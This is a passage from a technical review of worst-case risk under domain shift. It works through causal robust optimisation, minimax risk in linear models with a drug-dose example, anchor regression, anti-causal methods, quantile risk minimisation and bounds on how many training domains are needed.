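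The second half of this argument fails if Neural-TR misses the worst domain, because the procedure can stop while a much more damaging domain is still missing from the collection. In the two-variable example, CRO returned the classifier that predicts the opposite of X, with a reported worst-case risk of 0.18. Jalaldoust and colleagues call this classifier the best possible, but solving the linear programme for the other deterministic classifiers shows that it is only tied for best. It and the classifier that always predicts 1 both have a worst-case error of 0.96, and the other two classifiers have 1.00.

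### The coloured digits

The largest experiment used handwritten digits, with labels that depended on whether the digit was five or more. Colour agreement was again 0.9 and 0.8 in the two sources, and the mechanism for colour could change in the target. Jalaldoust and colleagues used Neural-TR to evaluate four classifiers:

| Training method | Worst-case error found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the pooled sources | 0.95 |
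| Group DRO | 0.90 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.65 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 0.25 |

The first three do worse than guessing at random. Group DRO offers almost no protection because colour predicts the label well in every mixture of the two sources. Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation aims to learn a representation for which the same classifier is best in every source. It does noticeably better but still relies on colour, and its worst-case error is much higher than in published benchmarks. Jalaldoust and colleagues explain this gap by noting that a benchmark tests a classifier on one held-out domain, while Neural-TR builds a domain to target the classifier's weaknesses.

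The greyscale classifier can't be compared fairly with the other three methods, because whoever removed the colour already knew that it was unreliable, and those methods had no such information. CRO reached a worst-case error of about 0.25 on the coloured images, but it also had extra information. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't directly comparable with the other methods, because they cannot use a selection diagram.

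CRO needed three rounds. It started from a random classifier with an error rate of 0.5, and in the first generated domain, green digits happened to be labelled 1 almost always. A classifier trained on this domain learnt to rely on colour, so Neural-TR then generated a domain in which red digits were almost always labelled 1. Colour was no use for predicting the label across both domains, so the next classifier relied on the digit's shape.

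These results are easier to trust than those from the two-variable example, because the search is much simpler. The diagram fixes how common each label is and what images look like for a given label and colour. The risk is therefore

R = Σ P(y) P*(c|y) e(y, c), summed over labels y and colours c,

where e(y, c) is the error rate on images with that label and colour, and only P*(c|y), the choice of colour in the target, can change. The risk is highest when every image with a given label has the colour that causes more errors. With two labels and two colours, an analyst can measure four error rates on source images and calculate the worst case exactly. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and a classifier gets 94% of green images labelled 1 and 96% of red images labelled 0 wrong. If these are the worse colours for each label, its worst-case error is 0.95.

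Neural-TR estimated the error rates on images from a generative network, so flaws in those images could affect its results. Real source images would be better for a problem this simple.

### Wrong diagrams

Every number above depends on the selection diagram. In the earlier case where poor lighting makes shape less reliable, the shape rule's error rate rises to 0.40. A diagram with an arrow only to colour excludes this domain, so the supposed upper bound would still be 0.25.

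Source data can reveal some mistakes in the causal diagram. If the diagram shows two sources sharing a mechanism with the target, they must also share it with each other, so an analyst can check whether that mechanism differs between them.

Jalaldoust and colleagues accept that a complete diagram is often unrealistic, and suggest extending the method to partly known diagrams. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's later paper, *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025), treats the diagram as a prior that may be partly wrong, and uses a few labelled target examples to choose between predictors. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) also starts from an unknown diagram, but it combines a trial in one population with health records from the target population. Without target data, the diagram has to come from knowledge of how the domains work. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample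 Settings?* (2026) points out that protection against the worst case may become a disadvantage once target data are available, because a predictor trained to withstand every admissible target may do worse on the actual one.

A correct diagram can also be too permissive. The diagram in the example allowed W to become the exact opposite of U, which would be unusual for a measuring device. Arrows cannot encode the assumption that a mechanism will change only slightly. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) instead centres its set of possible targets on a trusted model of the source. Each target in the set is a version of that model with changed mechanisms and surrounding conditions, and the method assumes that the true target lies within the set.

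Knowledge about the form of a mechanism can also narrow the set. The epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt and co-authors objected that standard selection diagrams miss some cases in which an experimental result carries over to a new population. Pearl (2019) replied in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* that these cases depend on constraints on the function that produces the outcome, which a fully non-parametric model leaves out. He defended causal models but conceded that the diagram alone may not contain everything an analyst knows. For worst-case risk, leaving out a true constraint makes the bound unnecessarily high. Jalaldoust and colleagues suggest adding assumptions such as linear mechanisms with normally distributed noise, and cite concurrent work that bounds risk in linear models when experts can specify a maximum size for the shift.

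### Images, text and scale

The theorems cover discrete variables, and each one must appear in the diagram. This was possible for the digits because the experimenters had created the colours themselves. Photographs and texts seldom come with a list of the variables that produced them. Jalaldoust and colleagues respond that their method complements representation learning, which works on such data but rarely offers guarantees. They intend it for problems where people know the structure. They also note in their slides that CRO needs large computing resources.

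In a later paper, *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) try to reduce the need for named variables by applying CRO to the representations that a pretrained network computes from images or text. They divide prediction into two steps, illustrated with panels of people who answer moral questions. The first step infers what sort of person is likely to have answered a given question, and the second predicts how such a person would answer. The mix of people can differ between panels, but the same sort of person gives the same answer to the same question in every panel.

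Source data determine only the combined result of the two steps, so many pairs of steps fit the data. The adversary applies a linear transformation to the representation, which changes the first step but not the second. The analyst no longer has to name the hidden characteristics, but must assume that the mechanism for the label is the same in every domain and that both steps have a simple form in the representation.

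On coloured digits with the correlation between colour and label reversed, this version of CRO was 76% accurate, while ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation, group DRO and three other methods were about 10% accurate. A classifier using only shape can reach about 75%, so this one seems to have stopped relying on colour. On two collections of real images, PACS and OfficeHome, this version of CRO was competitive with existing methods, although its main assumption holds only approximately there. The proof that it reaches the minimax risk again assumes an idealised optimiser.

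## What is the lowest worst-case risk any model can reach?

Causal Robust Optimisation searches repeatedly for the minimax risk. When the variables are related linearly, a formula can replace the search. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) derived one in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, for source data that leave some causal effects undetermined. No linear model can guarantee a worst-case risk below the value this formula gives, however many examples the same source domains supply.

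### A linear model with a hidden cause

Kostin and colleagues predict a number Y from a list of inputs X and measure risk by squared error. In every domain,

X = A + η and Y = β*ᵀX + ξ.

Here η is the natural variation in the inputs, β* contains the inputs' causal effects, and ξ is everything else that affects Y. The shift A is independent of η and ξ, and only its distribution differs between domains.

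A hidden common cause can make η and ξ correlated. For example, suppose X is the dose of a drug and Y is recovery time. Doctors give sicker patients higher doses, and sicker patients also recover more slowly, but the records omit how sick each patient was. A hospital that gives everyone a higher dose by policy has a positive A. Both P(x) and P(y|x) change there, as in the earlier example of a hospital that tests everyone.

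One source, the reference domain, has no shift. If R₀(β) is the risk there of a model with coefficients β, its risk in any other domain is

R₀(β) + (β* − β)ᵀ E[AAᵀ] (β* − β).

The second term is large if the model's coefficients are far from the true causal effects in the directions of the shift. The analyst chooses a matrix M that limits how large E[AAᵀ] can be in each direction.

### What the sources leave open

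Source data reveal causal effects only in directions in which the inputs shift between sources. If one hospital gives higher doses for reasons unrelated to severity, the difference in average recovery time between it and the reference hospital shows the effect of the dose. If two hospitals differ in their doses of two drugs, but those doses always rise together, the records show only the drugs' joint effect. If no source shifts the dose, the correlation between dose and recovery time could come from the drug, severity or both.

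Let β_S be the part of β* that lies in the seen directions. Any coefficients β_S + α, where α is orthogonal to every seen direction, are consistent with the source data. For each α, some correlation between η and ξ leaves all the means, variances and covariances in the sources unchanged.

Since α could be arbitrarily long, the worst-case risk could be infinite. Kostin and colleagues therefore assume that β* has a length of at most C, so α has a length of at most C_ker = √(C² − ‖β_S‖²). They also split the permitted shift M into γM_seen + γ′RRᵀ, where R contains the unseen directions in which a target may shift. Over all permitted shifts and all parameters that fit the sources, the worst-case risk is

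γ′(C_ker + ‖Rᵀβ‖)² + γ(β_S − β)ᵀM_seen(β_S − β) + R₀(β).

- R₀(β) is the risk in the reference domain.
- The term with γ is the cost of departing from the known causal effects when the inputs shift in seen directions.
- The term with γ′ is the cost of shifts in unseen directions. The model's coefficients there have length ‖Rᵀβ‖. The true effects can have length C_ker and the opposite sign, so the two lengths add up.

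Kostin and colleagues call this quantity the worst-case robust risk, and its lowest value over all β is the minimax risk. Partial transportability also considers every target that fits the sources, but it starts from a causal diagram. Kostin and colleagues instead rely on differences between several source domains.

### One drug and one hospital

Suppose that the only source is one hospital, where the dose has a variance of 1 and a model that predicts bX has a risk of 1 + (b − 0.5)². The drug's true effect is somewhere between −1 and 1, and g is the largest permitted value of E[A²]. There are no seen shifts, so the worst-case risk is

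g(1 + |b|)² + 1 + (b − 0.5)².

Ordinary least squares, which minimises the average squared error on the source data, gives b = 0.5, because patients on higher doses take longer to recover. But the records fit a true effect of −1 equally well, if the effect of severity is strong enough to hide the drug's benefit. In that case, if a new hospital raises every dose by one unit, recovery times fall by 1 while the model predicts a rise of 0.5. This gap of 1.5 adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the risk.

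| Unseen shift g | Best b | Minimax risk | Worst-case risk, least squares | Worst-case risk, ignoring the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.75 | 2.13 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.25 | 5.50 | 3.25 |

When g is 0.5 or more, the best model gives the dose a coefficient of zero. Zero is midway between the two extreme effects, and any other coefficient is further from one of them. Raising the coefficient from zero to a small positive b lowers the reference risk by about b, because the model can use the correlation, but raises the shift term by about 2gb. The worst-case risk therefore falls only if g is below 0.5. Kostin and colleagues give a general threshold above which the best model uses no unseen direction. In this example the threshold is g = 1, which is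 sufficient but not exact.

The minimum is over linear models, but if all the variables are normally distributed, nonlinear models can do no better. For g of 0.5 or more, suppose the true effect is either −1 or 1, with probabilities chosen so that its average cancels the correlation due to severity. The expected recovery time then doesn't depend on the dose, so the best prediction from any model is zero.

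The minimax model can be a poor choice if the true conditions are milder than the worst case. If the drug's effect is 0.5 and g = 1, ignoring the dose gives a risk of 1.50, while least squares gives 1.00. The analyst cannot determine from the source data whether this is the case.

Data from a second hospital that had changed its doses for unrelated reasons would identify the true effect. Suppose that effect is −1. For shifts of size g, the lowest worst-case risk is then 1 + 2.25g/(1 + g), which never exceeds 3.25. Without the second hospital, it is g + 1.25 for large shifts and grows without limit. At g = 10, the risk is 3.05 with the second hospital and 11.25 without it. Kostin and colleagues suggest using such calculations to choose the next experiment, by finding the shift that would most reduce the worst-case risk if observed.

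### Comparison with anchor regression

Anchor regression, a method that Dominik Rothenhäusler and co-authors published in 2021, trains a linear model to withstand shifts like those between the sources, magnified by a factor γ. Least squares on the pooled sources is the special case γ = 1. If a target shifts only in seen directions, the sources determine the worst-case risk exactly, and anchor regression with the right γ minimises it. The example with one hospital has no shifts to magnify, so anchor regression gives the same model as least squares.

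When the target also shifts in unseen directions, the worst-case risk of both methods rises by (C_ker + ‖Rᵀβ‖)² for each unit of γ′. The minimax risk rises by only C_ker² once the best model ignores those directions. In the example, these rates are 2.25 and 1. Anchor regression is close to optimal for very small unseen shifts but gets further from optimal as they grow. More recent methods can have the same limitation. For example, the uncertainty set in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) also expands only along differences between the observed environments.

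Kostin and colleagues checked the theory on simulated data with 15 inputs, a reference domain and six shifted sources, which left nine directions unseen. When the target shifted only in seen directions, the risks of anchor regression and their own method levelled off as the shift grew, while the risk of least squares rose steadily. When they added shifts in two unseen directions, all three risks rose, but their own method's risk rose much more slowly and stayed close to the theoretical minimum. They had chosen the true coefficients in the unseen directions to be as damaging as possible, and gave their method the true size of the unseen shift. The simulation therefore confirms the formula but does not show how often such damaging conditions occur in real data.

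### Predicting gene activity

For a test on real data, Kostin and colleagues used measurements of gene activity in 162,751 single cells. In some of the cells, experimenters had suppressed one gene. The team selected 28 genes that were always active in untreated cells and tried to predict the activity of each one from the three genes most strongly correlated with it.

For each problem, they trained models on 10,691 untreated cells plus 20 cells in which one of the three input genes was suppressed. They repeated this for each input gene, giving three training sets per problem. In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells had an unseen shift, meaning that one of the other two genes was suppressed. The rest had the same gene suppressed as in training. To vary the strength of the shift, they kept only a chosen fraction of the treated cells, those closest to the untreated average.

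They compared their method with least squares and three methods that use differences between sources:

- anchor regression;
- DRIG, a related method that also uses changes in variance;
- invariant causal prediction, which looks for inputs whose relationship with the target is the same in every source.

Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors when there were no unseen shifts, but both did worse than least squares with any share of unseen shifts. The new method did best in those cases, and its advantage grew with that share. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger.

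The change in ranking matches the theory's prediction, even though the data did not come from the model behind the theory. Suppressing a gene, for instance, can reduce the variance of its activity, whereas adding an independent shift can only increase it. But the results are averages over genes and training sets, so they do not show the worst case for any one gene. The comparison also left out ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients in all directions, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from identifying the unseen directions and how much from making smaller predictions generally.

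### The norm bound

The minimax risk depends heavily on C, the assumed limit on the length of β*. If the drug's effect could be anywhere between −2 and 2 instead of −1 and 1, the minimax risk at g = 1 would rise from 2.25 to 5.25. The best model would still ignore the dose, so in this case C affects the risk more than it affects the choice of model.

An analyst can tell from source data that C is too small if the known part β_S is already longer than C, but not that C is large enough, because every value of α fits the data equally well. The analyst has to justify C from other knowledge, such as trials of similar drugs. The bound also depends on the units. Recording a dose in grams instead of milligrams multiplies its coefficient by a thousand, so a single limit on the length of β* makes sense only if the inputs have comparable scales. In the gene experiment, Kostin and colleagues set C_ker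 to 1 for every problem.

### Beyond linear models

Kostin and colleagues name the linear setting as their main limitation and leave classification to future work. Their exact formula requires linearity and squared error, but the reason for the floor is more general. *Stable but Hidden* (2026) derives a similar result for functions that differ in ways the training data cannot reveal. Suppose that f + h and f − h fit the training data equally well. Any predictor must then have an average squared error of at least E[h²] on the target under at least one of them. If the analyst limits the size of h, the minimax error is the largest E[h²] within that limit. The predictor that achieves it lies at the centre of the functions that fit, as zero does in the drug example. *Stable but Hidden* notes that this is a worst-case result, so a particular predictor may still be close to the truth.

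Ignoring unstable inputs can also be optimal without assuming linearity. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) proves this for arbitrary predictors when the uncertainty set is wide enough. For any domain in the set, the proof constructs another in which the unstable inputs are independent of the label and the stable inputs, so a model gains nothing there by using them. *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for hidden factors that a method extracts from the inputs, and covers both yes-or-no and numerical labels. These results suit large shifts, but when the shift is small, as at g = 0.1 in the example, the best model still uses the unstable input to some extent.

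Nonlinear methods do not necessarily resolve what the sources leave undetermined. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) studies a training penalty that is zero when a model's errors are independent of its inputs. If the inputs and the label are jointly normal, least squares already meets this condition, so the penalty cannot favour the causal model over least squares. In the drug example, b = 0.5 would have zero penalty whether the drug helped or harmed.

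Guarantees for shifts of limited size are also harder to obtain for nonlinear models. Šola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, note that causal methods had provided such guarantees only in linear settings, and extend the approach to nonlinear models by learning a representation of the inputs. Kostin and colleagues expect their own results to hold for shifts that are linear in a suitable representation, but an analyst would then have to show that the representation captures the real shifts.

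### When the label causes the inputs

In many problems the label causes the inputs, as when a disease changes a blood test. Researchers call these problems anti-causal. A model that relies only on the label's causes is useless here because, as *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* points out, none of the inputs is a cause of the label. But the minimax risk can be much lower than in the drug example. Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-causal domain generalization*, assume that a change of domain adds an independent shift to the inputs and leaves the label alone. A linear model's risk is then

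R₀(β) + βᵀ E[AAᵀ] β.

This is Kostin and colleagues' expression with β* replaced by zero, so it contains no unknown causal effect and needs no norm bound. Suppose X is a blood test that responds to a disease, the reference risk is again 1 + (b − 0.5)², and new laboratory equipment can shift the readings. The worst-case risk is gb² + 1 + (b − 0.5)². At g = 1, the best b is 0.25, with a risk of 1.125 instead of 2.25. The minimax risk stays below 1.25 however large the shift, because the analyst can always ignore the test by setting b = 0.

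The analyst still needs to know in which directions the inputs tend to shift, and unlabelled data can show this. Saengkyongam and colleagues use labels from a few domains and inputs from many. One of their methods, mean-based invariant regularisation (MIR), works as follows:

1. Calculate the average inputs in every domain, with or without labels.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix V of these averages, which shows the directions in which domains differ most.
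3. Choose β to minimise the average risk on the labelled domains plus γβᵀVβ.

They prove that the quantity in step 3 equals the worst-case risk over all domains whose shifts exceed the labelled average by at most γV. A variant called VIR uses differences in the inputs' covariances instead of their averages. Neither method protects against shifts in directions that all the domains share, and the analyst must choose γ.

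Saengkyongam and colleagues tested MIR on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with coloured lamps and six light sensors. The task was to infer the brightness of one colour from the sensor readings while the brightness of another colour varied between domains. With labels from three to five of the five training domains, MIR's errors were lower than or similar to those of pooled ridge regression, anchor regression and group DRO in all six combinations of colours. MIR helped most when few domains had labels.

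They tested VIR on 128 surgical patients, treating each patient as a domain. The task was to predict changes in stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps per beat, from the patient's blood pressure waveform. VIR had a lower average error on new patients than ridge regression and group DRO, whether 20 or 127 patients had labels. With all the labels available, it also had lower errors on the hardest patients.

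A method can reduce large errors by making all its predictions smaller. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore measured the rank correlation between predictions and true values within each patient, and found a median of around 0.8 for both VIR and ridge regression. This rules out a loss of tracking accuracy but not uniform shrinkage, which leaves the order unchanged. Better evidence against shrinkage as the explanation is that ridge regression still had higher errors than VIR after they tuned its overall shrinkage over a wide range. VIR did noticeably better when they chose γ using the test patient's labels, and they describe the choice of γ as an open problem.

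The guarantee assumes that shifts do not affect the label. Patients differ in age and arterial stiffness, which affect the label, stroke volume, as well as the waveform. To remove these differences, Saengkyongam and colleagues subtracted each patient's averages, so the model predicts changes in stroke volume rather than its level. If an analyst wrongly treats a causal problem as anti-causal, the calculated worst-case risk can be far too low. In the drug example at g = 1, the analyst would choose b = 0.25 and expect a risk of at most 1.125, but the risk could reach 2.625 if the drug's true effect were −1.

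## How many training domains are needed to bound risk on a new one?

In Kostin and colleagues' model, more examples from the same sources never lower the minimax risk, but data from a new source can. How many sources are enough depends on how the next domain relates to them. The usual assumption is that all the domains, including the next one, are random draws from one distribution, as when a hospital group picks sites by lottery from a complete list. This distribution then largely replaces the uncertainty set, and the resulting bounds apply to the average domain or to most domains, not to every one.

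### Nine held-out domains and a tenth

Suppose the group has a finished model, draws nine hospitals at random, measures the model's risk in each, and then draws a tenth. Only the order of the draw distinguishes the tenth from the others, so each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest risk. The tenth therefore has a higher risk than all the other nine with probability at most one in ten. This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the domains does not change their joint distribution. It does not require independence, so the group can draw from its list without replacement.

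The highest of the nine risks is thus an upper bound on the tenth with probability at least 90%. It is also a lower bound on worst-case risk if the nine hospitals belong to the uncertainty set. With n held-out domains, the chance that the next one has a higher risk than all of them is at most 1/(n + 1), so a 95% bound requires 19 domains and a 99% bound requires 99.

If the group estimates each risk from 400 labelled examples, it should add the earlier margin of 0.061 to the highest observed error rate. The bound then holds with probability at least 85%. The group doesn't need to correct for nine comparisons, because sampling error can make the bound fail only if the estimate for the domain with the highest true risk among the nine is too low by more than the margin.

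The 90% probability is over the draw of all ten hospitals together. Once the group has its nine results, the share of hospitals with a higher risk than the worst of the nine could be well above a tenth. That share exceeds γ with probability at most (1 − γ)⁹, which is about 5% when γ is 0.28. The group can therefore be 95% confident only that the share is at most 28%. To lower this bound to 10% at the same confidence, it needs 29 hospitals.

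The argument fails if the nine hospitals supplied the training data. In an extreme case, the model recognises each hospital from a tag on its images and has memorised their labels. It makes no errors on the nine and guesses everywhere else, so the tenth is almost certain to be the worst. Using the nine to choose between several models causes a milder version of the same problem.

Held-out examples from the training domains are not a substitute for held-out domains. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) point out in *Finding lost DG* that held-out domains give an unbiased estimate of average risk on new domains, while held-out examples from the training domains give an optimistic one. When they tuned linear classifiers on wildlife photographs, accuracy at new camera locations was 45.4% using held-out locations for tuning and 38.8% using held-out photographs from the training locations.

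The argument also fails if the tenth hospital is selected differently from the first nine. For example, it may be in another country, or the first nine may have volunteered because they keep good records. An adversary who picks the domain breaks the symmetry completely, a case that *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* analyses as a game.

### Quantile risk minimisation

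Eastwood and colleagues' quantile risk extends this idea to training. For a model h and a level α, it is the smallest t for which

Pr(R(h; P) ≤ t) ≥ α, with the domain P drawn at random.

A new domain's risk is then at most t with probability at least α. At α = 0.5, t is the median risk. At α = 1, t is the worst-case risk, ignoring any set of domains with probability zero.

To estimate this quantile, Eastwood and colleagues measure the model's risk on each training domain, smooth these risks into a continuous distribution, and read off the α-quantile. They then adjust the model to lower it. The smoothing gives the distribution a tail beyond the highest training risk. As α approaches 1, the quantile moves further into this tail and stays low only if the model has nearly the same risk in every domain. In linear models, under further conditions, the method then recovers the true causal coefficients.

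Eastwood and colleagues' convergence theorem covers every model in a class at once, so it also applies to a model fitted to the training domains. With high probability, the estimated quantile at level α is within ε₁ of the true quantile at level α − ε₂. The error ε₁ shrinks with more examples per domain, and ε₂ shrinks with more domains. If α is 0.90 and ε₂ is 0.15, for example, the estimate is reliable for only 75% of domains. They acknowledge that a tight bound needs many domains, and that with only a few, α still controls how cautious the model is but is no longer a precise probability.

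In a simulation with 1,000 domains, training at each α gave the lowest risk at the matching quantile. For a test on real data, they used iWildCam, with 243 camera traps for training and 48 for testing:

| Training | Mean risk | Median | 90% quantile | Highest of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| α = 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
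| α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

The two highest levels of α did best overall, but the highest risk did not fall steadily as α rose. Quantile training also lowered the mean risk, though it is not designed to. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or harder than the training cameras.

On a molecular dataset with 43,793 test domains, training at α = 0.99 cut the highest risk from 16.04 to 7.16, while the mean rose only from 0.051 to 0.053. But these domains contain 3.6 molecules on average, so the highest domain risk may reflect a single badly predicted molecule.

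On the coloured digits, with sources at 0.9 and 0.8 and a target at 0.1, the method reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 27.9% for ordinary training and 72.1% for a model trained on greyscale images. Without a period of ordinary training first, the method reached only 53.4%. The pressure towards equal risks is a better explanation for its success than the quantile guarantee, since only shape is equally reliable in both sources. The guarantee cannot explain the result because there were only two training domains and the target was not a random draw from the same distribution.

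### Are worst-case bounds too cautious?

Eastwood and colleagues object that the worst case rarely happens and that worst-case methods have to restrict how domains can differ, for instance to covariate shift. Such restrictions are hard to justify when nobody knows what causes the shifts. As an alternative, they propose selecting 100 US hospitals at random, labelling data from each, training at the desired α and then using the model in all US hospitals. It would succeed in about a fraction α of them. They concede that this would be expensive, that new hospitals could undermine it, and that real hospitals are rarely independent, since they share funders and suppliers.

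An advantage of the proposal is that the people collecting the data can make its main assumption roughly true. It suits a user who can tolerate some failures and detect them. But a quantile doesn't limit the risk in the remaining domains. In a network of 1,000 hospitals, a model that meets its target at α = 0.95 could be useless in 50 of them, and the patients there would bear all the harm. In the iWildCam results, training at α = 0.75 improved the 90% quantile but gave a slightly higher maximum risk than ordinary training.

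Raising α requires many more domains, because rare failures are hard to rule out by sampling. To be 95% confident that no more than one domain in 1,000 exceeds a limit, an analyst would need to test about 3,000 random domains and find none that does, and few fields have that many. Where such rare failures are unacceptable, the guarantee has to come from an assumption about how domains can differ, even though that assumption is hard to justify.

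### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

Many methods try to improve on ordinary training, which pools all the examples, by using information about which domain each example came from. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best of them. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022) offers a mathematical explanation.

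They consider n random domains with m examples each, and measure excess risk: how far a model's average risk over all domains exceeds the lowest average that any model in the class can reach. Under covariate shift, and for typical classes of models, the excess risk of ordinary training is at most proportional to

1/√(mn) + 1/√n.

The first term depends on the total number of examples, and the second depends only on the number of domains. Ignoring constants, the terms are 0.003 and 0.316 for 100,000 examples from ten hospitals. The same number of examples from 1,000 hospitals would reduce the second term to 0.032.

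Gouk and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a faster rate on the hardest problems of this kind. Their proof uses domains that each contain a single distinct case. If the domains are hospitals, a thousand records from one hospital are all copies of the same record, so n hospitals provide only n useful examples, and knowing which hospital each came from doesn't help.

They reach similar conclusions in two narrower settings, where fewer domains can be enough:

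- If no model's risk differs by more than σ between any two domains, a small number of domains adds at most σ to the excess risk.
- If every domain contains the same inputs, and none is more than ρ times as common in one domain as in another, the second term disappears for models that fit the training data perfectly. Plenty of data from one hospital can then suffice.

The choice of model class can bring a problem closer to the first setting. In a test with digits placed at different positions in a larger image, a convolutional network that ignores position needed few training domains, while a network that doesn't ignore it needed many more.

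Specialised methods that exploit extra knowledge, such as a causal diagram, can still do better on a particular problem, because these results concern average risk and the hardest problems in each setting. The results also do not give an error rate for a trained model, because the best model in the class may itself be poor.

The first version of the paper, *Finding lost DG*, also converts the average into a bound for most domains. Li and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, by which a random domain's risk is, with probability at least 1 − κ, at most

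A + √(V(1 − κ)/κ),

where A is the average risk and V is the variance of the risk between domains. The variance is unknown, but for losses between 0 and 1 it cannot exceed A, so they replace V with A. For an average risk of 0.05, this gives a bound of 0.72 for 90% of domains and a useless 1.02 for 95%.

Markov's inequality gives a simpler bound, A/κ, which is lower than the converted bound whenever the latter is below 1. If the average risk is at most 0.05, at least 90% of domains have a risk of at most 0.50, because otherwise the average would exceed 0.05. Cantelli's inequality is useful if the analyst knows that the variance between domains is small. With a standard deviation of 0.03, it reduces the bound from 0.50 to 0.14. But Li and colleagues warn that a small variance across the training domains does not guarantee a small variance across all domains.

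### A lower bound on the number of domains

Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove that having too few training domains can limit learning even with unlimited data from each one. In their hard case, the correct labels of k inputs vary from domain to domain. For each input, one label is correct in most domains, and the learner has to find out which.

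For example, suppose a test result indicates disease in 55% of hospitals and good health in the other 45%. All the records from one hospital show only what the result means there. We would need to sample about 270 hospitals at random to have a 95% chance that the majority in the sample matches the true majority.

For n training domains, the theorem states that the excess risk of the best method, on the hardest distribution over domains, is at least

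c · min{(k − 1)/(nh), √((k − 1)/n)}.

Here c is an unspecified constant, and h is the smallest permitted gap between the shares of domains with each label, which is 0.10 in the example. The number of inputs, k, can be as large as the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible combination. The theorem requires at least as many domains as the VC dimension. Halving the excess risk then takes two to four times as many domains.

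Wang and colleagues count at most six domains in each of the seven standard benchmark datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used. In their experiments with coloured digits, ordinary training reached an accuracy of 67.0% with four training domains, 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192. They drew each domain's level of agreement between colour and label uniformly from 0 to 1, so with many domains the pooled data contain almost no link between the two. They tested at an agreement of 0.5, the centre of that range, so the improvement is evidence about a typical domain, not an extreme one.

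They also claim that their theorem predicts that future methods will fail on the original coloured digits, which have two training domains. This claim is too strong, because a lower bound for the hardest distribution does not apply to every distribution. Eastwood and colleagues provide a counterexample, reaching 71.4% accuracy with the same two training domains.

### The domain shattering dimension

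An average error of 0.25 could come from a model that is always right in three quarters of domains and always wrong in the rest. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) therefore ask how many training domains a learner needs to keep its error below a limit τ in nearly all domains. Their only assumption about how the domains are related is that some model in the class has an error below a stricter limit τ′ in every domain that can occur.

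Ordinary training can fail at this task because it favours the model with the lowest average error. Dwork and colleagues instead choose the model with the lowest maximum error over the training domains, which is the criterion used in group DRO.

The number of training domains needed depends on the domain shattering dimension, d, which is the size of the largest shattered set of domains. A set is shattered if, for every way of splitting it in two, some model has an error below τ′ in all the domains of the first part and above τ in all those of the second. With two domains, this requires four models: one that succeeds in both, one that fails in both, and two that each succeed in a different one. Knowing that a model succeeds in one domain is then not enough to infer whether it succeeds in the other.

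With n training domains and accurate estimates of each model's error in them, the share of domains where the chosen model's error exceeds τ is, with probability 1 − δ, at most of the order of

(d log² n + log(1/δ))/n.

Dwork and colleagues prove a lower bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/n, so no method can do much better. The bound applies to a slightly enlarged family of domains and a somewhat stricter error limit.

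With only two rules, colour and shape, d is at most 1, because shattering two domains takes four models. Suppose τ is 0.30. The shape rule's error is 0.25 everywhere, so the learner will choose shape if colour's error exceeds τ in any training domain. Colour's errors in the two source domains are 0.10 and 0.20, so the learner chooses colour. Even if those domains were drawn at random, we could be 95% confident only that colour's error exceeds τ in at most 78% of domains. If its error stayed within τ in 29 random domains, that bound would fall to 10%.

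For richer classes, Dwork and colleagues show that d is at most proportional to the VC dimension times log(1/(τ − τ′)). Any class that can be learned from enough examples of one domain can therefore be learned, in their sense, from enough domains. If all the domains are similar, d is 1 no matter how complex the models are.

The dimension is generally hard to compute, and the formulas omit constants, so developers can rarely use them to work out how many hospitals to recruit. Training data also cannot confirm that one model is good in every possible domain. Testing a finished model on fresh held-out domains is a more direct check, and the number needed does not depend on d. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether a learner that could adjust its model using unlabelled examples from the new domain would need fewer training domains.

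## What can unlabelled examples from the target domain tell us?

A hospital considering a diagnostic model usually has plenty of its own X-rays long before specialists confirm the diagnoses. These unlabelled images show which inputs the model will receive there, so the analyst no longer has to guess the target's P(x). But they carry no information about P(y|x), and Ben-David and colleagues proved that such data can give no guarantee without further assumptions.

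*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) keeps the target's unlabelled inputs fixed and searches for the most damaging labels those inputs could plausibly have.

### The disagreement bound

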